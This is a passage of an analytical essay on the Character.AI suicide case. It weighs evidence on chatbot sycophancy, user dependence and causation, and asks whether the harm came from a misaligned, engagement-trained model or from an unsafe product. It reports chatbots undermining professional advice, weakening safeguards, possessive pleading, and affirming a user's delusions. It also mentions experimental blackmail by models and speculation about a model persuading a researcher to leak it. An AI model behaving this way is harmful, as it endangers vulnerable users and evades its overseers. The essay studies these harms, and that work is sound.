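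Late in the therapist conversation, the user mentioned that their real psychiatrist thought the drug was helping. The character replied, "Forget the professional advice for a moment," and later advised the user to trust their instincts, whereas a sycophantic reply might have followed the user's change of tone. The character was now defending a wish it had earlier given in to, even though the user had begun to doubt it. Sycophancy can turn into pressure, without any change in the model, when a chatbot keeps supporting an idea the user has started to question.

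Hengesbach and Winters describe their test as an exploration. It involved a single tester who kept pushing in one direction, and no real patient, so it shows that these characters can behave this way but not how often they do. The results also don't closely match Sewell's logs. In the test, safeguards weakened as the conversation grew longer, whereas the Daenerys character still objected to suicide by name after months of conversation, and its safeguards failed because of Sewell's choice of words.

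### Dependence, and which way it runs

The evidence that Sewell was dependent on Character.AI is stronger than the evidence of sycophancy or emotional manipulation. According to *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, he searched the house for old devices when his parents took his phone. He once borrowed his mother's computer for schoolwork and used it to open a new email account so he could create another Character.AI account. After his parents took the phone for the last time, he tried to get back on the app through his mother's Kindle and work computer. A journal entry describes how much it pained him that "Dany" was always on his mind.

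Garcia at first understood this as a screen addiction. She told Barron that as she read more of his chats, she came to think he had been grieving, and that by taking the phone she had unknowingly cut him off from someone he loved. Both descriptions fit the definition of dependence, but they suggest different responses. Parents who suspect an addiction will probably take the device away. But if a child is attached to a character as he might be to a person, suddenly losing it could itself be dangerous.

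Other young people describe similar feelings. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) draws on 3,930 Reddit posts about AI companions that appeared to come from teenagers. The posts describe comfort and a chance to rehearse relationships, but also dependence and trouble at school. Knowing that the companion was artificial did not prevent guilt, grief or distress, so a user can believe Character.AI's disclaimer and still experience them.

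The study by Namvarpour and colleagues can't show how common such experiences are, because the researchers searched for posts about attachment, distress and overuse. They also used a language model to guess the writers' ages from clues such as mentions of parents and exams, and did not verify the results. People's descriptions of their own experience are more direct evidence of how chatbots affect them than tests of chatbot replies, but they do not measure harm.

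In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to separate dependence from its consequences. They examined 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika. In 63.2 per cent of the conversations they found at least one sign of emotional overreliance, which they define as reliance that becomes compulsive or exclusive or weakens a person's autonomy. They found visible signs of harm in 10.5 per cent, or about twelve conversations. Most of the conversations that showed overreliance therefore showed no harm, though transcripts don't record what happens offline. Nguyen and colleagues cite Garcia's suit as one reason for the research, but they excluded 41 transcripts that consisted only of role-play because a fictional persona's words may not reflect the user's real state of mind, a rule that would have been hard to apply to much of what Sewell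 wrote to Daenerys.

The largest study of Character.AI's users is *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 1,131 American adults, 237 of whom also shared their chats. Only 11.8 per cent gave companionship as their main reason for using the app, but 51 per cent described their chatbot in terms such as friend or romantic partner. People often start using the app for entertainment and come to have something closer to a relationship with the chatbot, or at least to describe it that way.

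Heavier chatbot use in general was associated with higher well-being, but use mainly for companionship was associated with lower well-being (regression coefficient −0.48, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.70 to −0.25). This negative association was stronger among people who used the chatbots intensively and among those who confided a lot in them. The findings count against treating hours on the app as a measure of harm, and are consistent with the concern about users like Sewell, who confided in a character and treated it as a partner.

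The survey by Zhang and colleagues doesn't show that companionship with a chatbot made anyone unhappy, because it measured use and well-being at the same time. Loneliness was one of the six things its well-being questions covered, so a lonely person who went to the app for company would have scored lower before sending a message. Zhang and colleagues found that people with fewer close contacts were more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship, although the link was weak. Single people were slightly less likely to do so, which doesn't fit well with the idea that users are simply replacing a missing partner. They also found no evidence that chatbot companionship weakened the link between having few friends and feeling worse.

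The OpenAI and MIT study, a controlled comparison of text and voice chatbots, linked heavier daily use to loneliness and dependence. As Hengesbach and Winters summarize it, heavier users also socialized less with real people, and dependence was higher among those who regarded the chatbot as a friend. Although the comparison was controlled, these findings are correlations, so they don't show the direction of cause. Loneliness and heavy use could each increase the other.

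Sewell's case has the same ambiguity. Early on, he told a therapist character that no one loved him, but in his journal he listed "not being lonely" among the things he was grateful for. He may have turned to the characters because he was lonely, found that they helped, and become lonelier as he gave up other people and activities.

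## What the case can show about harm from AI systems in use

Deployment-level harm is harm to people from an AI system already released to the public. Much writing on AI safety is about forecasts of future systems or bad behaviour that researchers have produced in tests. Sewell's death drew attention because he was a real person using an ordinary app. But his death counts as harm from an AI system only if the app helped to cause it.

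General causation is whether a product can cause a kind of harm at all, and specific causation is whether it caused the harm in a particular case. Research on large populations showed that cigarettes can cause disease, but could not prove why any one smoker fell ill. Garcia's case had more evidence on the specific question than on the general one. It offered months of one boy's messages, but Freethink's *A tragedy, a lawsuit, and the birth of an AI moral panic* points out that there was little good research on how chatbots affect young people's mental health. A single case can settle the general question when nothing else could have produced the result, as when a phone battery catches fire, but one suicide can't show that chatbots cause suicide, because teenagers died by suicide long before chatbots existed.

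### With no companion, or with a better one

Knox and colleagues define an AI companion as harming someone if that person ends up worse off overall than they would have been without it or with a more responsibly designed one. In one of their examples, a jealous companion that isolates its user counts as harmful if a better-designed one would not have done so. They do not weigh such harm against the product's benefits to other people.

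Sewell would plausibly have been better off if he had never downloaded Character.AI, but nobody can establish this. His mother described him as a well-adjusted student and athlete before he used the app, and his trouble at school came during the ten months he used it, which supports her case. But depression often begins in adolescence, he told a character early on that no one loved him, and without Character.AI, a lonely boy might have found another app.

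"No companion" could also mean taking the app away in February 2024, which might have made things worse. In *Alignment Is Not Enough*, Pasandi and Pasandi (2026) describe how Replika's maker removed romantic and sexual chat in February 2023 without warning its users. Many grieved as if a relationship had ended. A Harvard Business School working paper found that the share of posts about mental health on a Replika forum rose from 0.13 to 0.65 per cent. Because the company chose the date, users' existing loneliness cannot easily explain the timing, so the finding is better evidence of general causation than a survey would be. However, the study measured forum posts rather than illness or deaths, and it only covers the effects of losing a companion. Sewell might have been better off if he had never used the Daenerys chatbot, but losing his phone might still have put him in more danger in the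 days that followed.

Comparing the app with a better-designed companion is easier, because it requires imagining only a few changes. Jain told the Center for Humane Technology that in the chats her side could read, Sewell saw no pop-up with advice to get help, and nothing alerted his parents or the police. A pop-up triggered by the word "suicide" would have appeared months before he died. It might have done little, since he had brushed off a therapist character that suggested a hotline. An alert to his parents would probably have mattered more, since they could have told his therapist about the app.

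Freethink concedes that failing to warn anyone might amount to negligence. But it argues that many users act out crises they are not having, and that flagging every dramatic scene would waste emergency workers' time. This is a strong objection to calling the police but a weaker one to notifying a 14-year-old's parents.

The definition is difficult to apply if the app made Sewell no worse but a better one would have saved him. That is a harm under Knox and colleagues' comparison, but they also say that merely failing to benefit someone is not a harm, which seems to rule it out.

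### Objections to blaming the chatbot

In Techdirt's *Human Problems*, legal scholars Kevin Frazier, Brian Frye, Michael Goodyear and Jess Miers argue against blaming chatbots. They think AI is the latest scapegoat, after people blamed the printing press for immorality, comic books and rock music for delinquency, and video games for violence. They argue that suicide, the second leading cause of death among young people, has no single cause, and that the risk comes from a combination of things such as childhood trauma, isolation, discrimination, poor access to mental health care and a gun in the home. In Sewell's case they list anxiety, depression, withdrawal from teachers and classmates, lateness, lack of sleep and access to a firearm.

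The scholars conclude that technology "doesn't cause suicide". They grant that a chatbot might pass the law's "but-for" test, meaning that the death would not have happened without it. But the law also requires proximate cause, a connection close enough to justify holding the defendant responsible, and they think the link between a chatbot and a suicide is usually too weak. They also worry that lawmakers who treat suicide as a technology problem will turn to age checks and mandatory disclosures, and may neglect what public health experts recommend, such as keeping lethal means away from people at risk and making mental health care easier to get.

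That conclusion goes further than the argument for it. If suicide has many causes, a chatbot can be one of them, and Jain has said that nobody on her side disputes that other things in Sewell's life may have played a part. Some items on the scholars' list, such as his sleeplessness and withdrawal, may themselves be effects of the app, since they became noticeable after he began using it. But Character.AI had nothing to do with the gun being there, and without access to it he might have survived, regardless of what the chatbot wrote. Keeping guns away from teenagers may therefore be the surer way to save lives, but that doesn't rule out the chatbot as a cause.

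The scholars' legal prediction is untested because the case settled before any court ruled on proximate cause. They also write that the system promptly halted Sewell's earlier conversations about suicide. Barron's account of the logs doesn't support this, because although the character objected, the role-play resumed within minutes in at least one conversation.

Freethink disputes what the messages mean. It prints more of the reply in which the character seemed to dismiss Sewell's hesitation about killing himself, including "You can't do that! Don't even consider that!" and a description of the character weeping. Read in full, the message is a clumsy attempt to talk him out of it and doesn't support the charge that the character encouraged him, but Pasandi and Pasandi quote only the damaging part. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *‘Social media on steroids’* (2026), an interview with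 Jain, states that the character never de-escalated, although Jain said in 2024 that it had dissuaded him at times.

The character's messages urging the boy not to kill himself do not show that the app was harmless, because a chatbot can send such messages and still, over months, take the place of people who might have helped him.

Another objection is that Sewell probably knew he was talking to a machine. In *A 14-Year-Old Boy Killed Himself to Get Closer to a Chatbot*, Turkle and Pataranutaporn warn that a chatbot only performs emotion and that presuming it can care is dangerous. If that mistake were the only danger, people who know a chatbot can't care should be safe.

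Nathan Labenz offers a counterexample in *Mind Hacked by AI*, an October 2024 episode of his podcast *The Cognitive Revolution*. He read out a post from LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, by Blaked, a software engineer who had studied AI safety for years and thought of language models as "stupid autocompletes". In late 2022, after a bad year and a break-up, Blaked spent several days talking to a character called Charlotte and fell in love with it. Understanding how the model worked did not prevent this. The attachment ended only when Charlotte, after a restart, began to describe how it manipulated people. The teenagers whose Reddit posts Namvarpour and colleagues studied also became attached despite knowing what a chatbot was.

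Some users credit companions with helping them through suicidal thoughts. In a 2024 study that Pasandi and Pasandi summarize, Maples and colleagues surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika. The students were lonelier than most people but felt well supported by the chatbot, and 3 per cent, or about 30 of them, said it had halted their suicidal thoughts. That figure depends on what the students believed had helped them, and a survey of users is likely to miss people who had a bad experience and left. The figure deserves the same caution as the testimony of people who blame a chatbot for a death. If both groups are right, companions help some people and endanger others, so a ban could do harm as well as good.

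### From one death to many users

Jain told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism that about 250 people had contacted her organization since May 2024 about harm they attributed to chatbots, from lost sleep to suicide. Roughly 80 per cent were men. They had all chosen to contact a group known for suing chatbot companies, so their number doesn't measure how often chatbots hurt users. Among Character.AI's millions of users, some people will die by suicide whatever the app does. To find out whether it raises the risk, researchers would have to compare its users with similar people who don't use it.

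The calls are more useful as a guide to the kinds of harm people report, many of which do not resemble Sewell's. Jacob Irwin, a 31-year-old whom Jain represents, came to believe he had discovered how to bend time, and she says ChatGPT repeatedly assured him that he had. A safeguard against romance with a fictional character would not have helped him.

Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, used simulation to try to generalize from real cases. They collected 18 cases, three for each of six conditions: addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide. Sewell's is one of the suicide cases. OpenAI's GPT-5 labelled what the chatbot had done in each case and what followed. It then wrote five variations of each case for each of 24 user groups, which differed in age, sex and income, for a total of 2,160 scenarios.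 It also wrote the user's messages for each scenario in advance and made them more alarming in stages, based on clinical descriptions of how a condition develops.

The researchers fed these messages to GPT-5, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, Google's Gemma 3 and Euryale, a model adapted by enthusiasts and popular for role-play. This produced 157,054 exchanges. They used GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, to rate whether each reply made harm more likely, less likely or neither. Excluding the opening small talk, it rated 53 per cent of replies as helpful and 37 per cent as harmful.

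In the suicide scenarios, 91.9 per cent of GPT-5's replies were rated helpful, while 58.7 per cent of Euryale's were rated harmful. The user's age, sex and income explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in results overall. These results suggest that one model can respond far better than another to the same person, which bears on the comparison with a better-designed companion. But GPT-5 came out in 2025, so its scores don't show what Character.AI could have built in 2023.

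The models also tended to do worse early on, when users only hinted at trouble. In one scenario a user described putting their affairs in order, and Gemma praised this as practical. Sewell's talk of "coming home" was a similar hint. With neutral replies left out, the share of helpful replies rose from 52.1 per cent in the first stage to 62.1 per cent in the third. This is a better measure than the one Archiwaranguprok and colleagues emphasize, which is that 54.8 per cent of the harmful replies came in the first two stages. Those stages supplied about half of all the messages, so the excess is small.

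The study used simulated users, so it cannot show how a chatbot affects a real person. GPT-5 wrote their messages beforehand, so the models' replies could not calm them or make them worse. The study measures what models write to simulated users in trouble, as judged by another model that was not given the earlier conversation. None of the four models was Character.AI's, and the researchers gave them no character to play.

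The study also cannot confirm that the chatbot contributed to Sewell's death, because that is its starting assumption. Its entry for him refers to "romanticized messaging that encouraged self-harm", which is Garcia's account of a disputed point. The 18 entries also cover fewer than 18 real cases, because two men appear twice, under different conditions, and one entry describes researchers who posed as vulnerable teenagers.

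### How writers on AI safety use the case

Jain told Harris that public discussion of AI had been mostly hypothetical, and that her group had been waiting for "a concrete use case of AI harms". She expected it to involve a child, and within minutes of phoning Garcia she knew she had found it. Sewell's death suited that purpose because he was young and his chats were vivid, but for the same reasons it is a poor guide to what usually happens to people who use companion chatbots.

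Labenz was more cautious, saying he did not know enough to judge what Character.AI had done and mentioning access to guns as a contributing factor. He still thought a reasonable duty of care would include some system for recognizing when a user talks about suicide. He also discussed more capable AI. Blaked had written that a truly powerful system might have talked its user into setting it free, and Labenz imagined a lonely researcher at an AI company who falls for a model and leaks it. His argument connects Sewell's story to older fears about losing control of AI, because in both a person acts on an attachment to a machine. But the researcher could do this even if the model had no aims of its own.

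Pasandi and Pasandi treat the case as a lesson about alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. They argue that training on people's ratings of individual replies misses harm that builds up over months, because dependence develops over the whole relationship rather than in any one message. They want companies to assess, before release, what kind of relationship a product is likely to create, and to accept stricter duties when it encourages deep bonds.

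Sewell's last exchange fits the argument well because the final reply looks harmless on its own. The claim that alignment methods are structurally unable to deal with such harm is less convincing. A developer could have another model read the entire history before rating a reply, a task that would be tedious for a person.

The Bureau ran its interview with Jain in July 2026 as part of a series called *Misaligned*. In the first episode, alignment researcher Aengus Lynch showed how AI models resort to blackmail in controlled experiments, and the Bureau presents Jain's cases as the same technology doing damage in the real world. The behaviour is different, though, because a model that blackmails someone uses a threat to get a result. The character in Sewell's published chats makes demands, but there is no sign that it was working towards anything outside the story. The comparison is the Bureau's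 own, and its article doesn't quote Lynch on Sewell.

### A misaligned system or an unsafe product

These writers allow two readings of the case. Character.AI's model may have been pursuing a goal at odds with Sewell's interests, such as keeping him in conversation. A habit that training for engagement had rewarded would count as a goal here, even without a conscious wish. Or the company may simply have released an unsafe product, an imitation of a human lover that was open to children and had no alerts and no way to recognize a euphemism.

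The final messages fit the product-safety reading better. Sewell could keep talking only if he stayed alive, so asking him to come home makes more sense as the next line of a love story than as a way to keep him engaged. This isn't decisive, since a model might learn to plead with users because pleading usually keeps them talking, without predicting where it could lead. The earlier demand that he stay faithful fits either reading. The company may also have both trained for engagement and neglected safety.

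The remedy would depend on whether the harm came from an unsafe product or from training that rewards attachment. Alerts and age checks could do a lot to fix the first problem. With the second, a model may keep creating attachment in ways that filters weren't designed to catch.

Most of the evidence that could decide between the readings would have to come from Character.AI. Training records would show whether longer sessions or return visits counted as success. If the company kept older versions of its model, researchers could check whether jealousy and pleading became more common after a particular round of training. They could also look at characters with non-romantic descriptions. If a schoolteacher character also begged users not to leave, that would point towards training for engagement, but if only romantic characters were possessive, it would look more like imitation.

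Complaints from users, internal warnings about suicide and decisions to postpone safeguards would support the product-safety reading. Sewell's complete, unedited chats, including his last messages, would help too.
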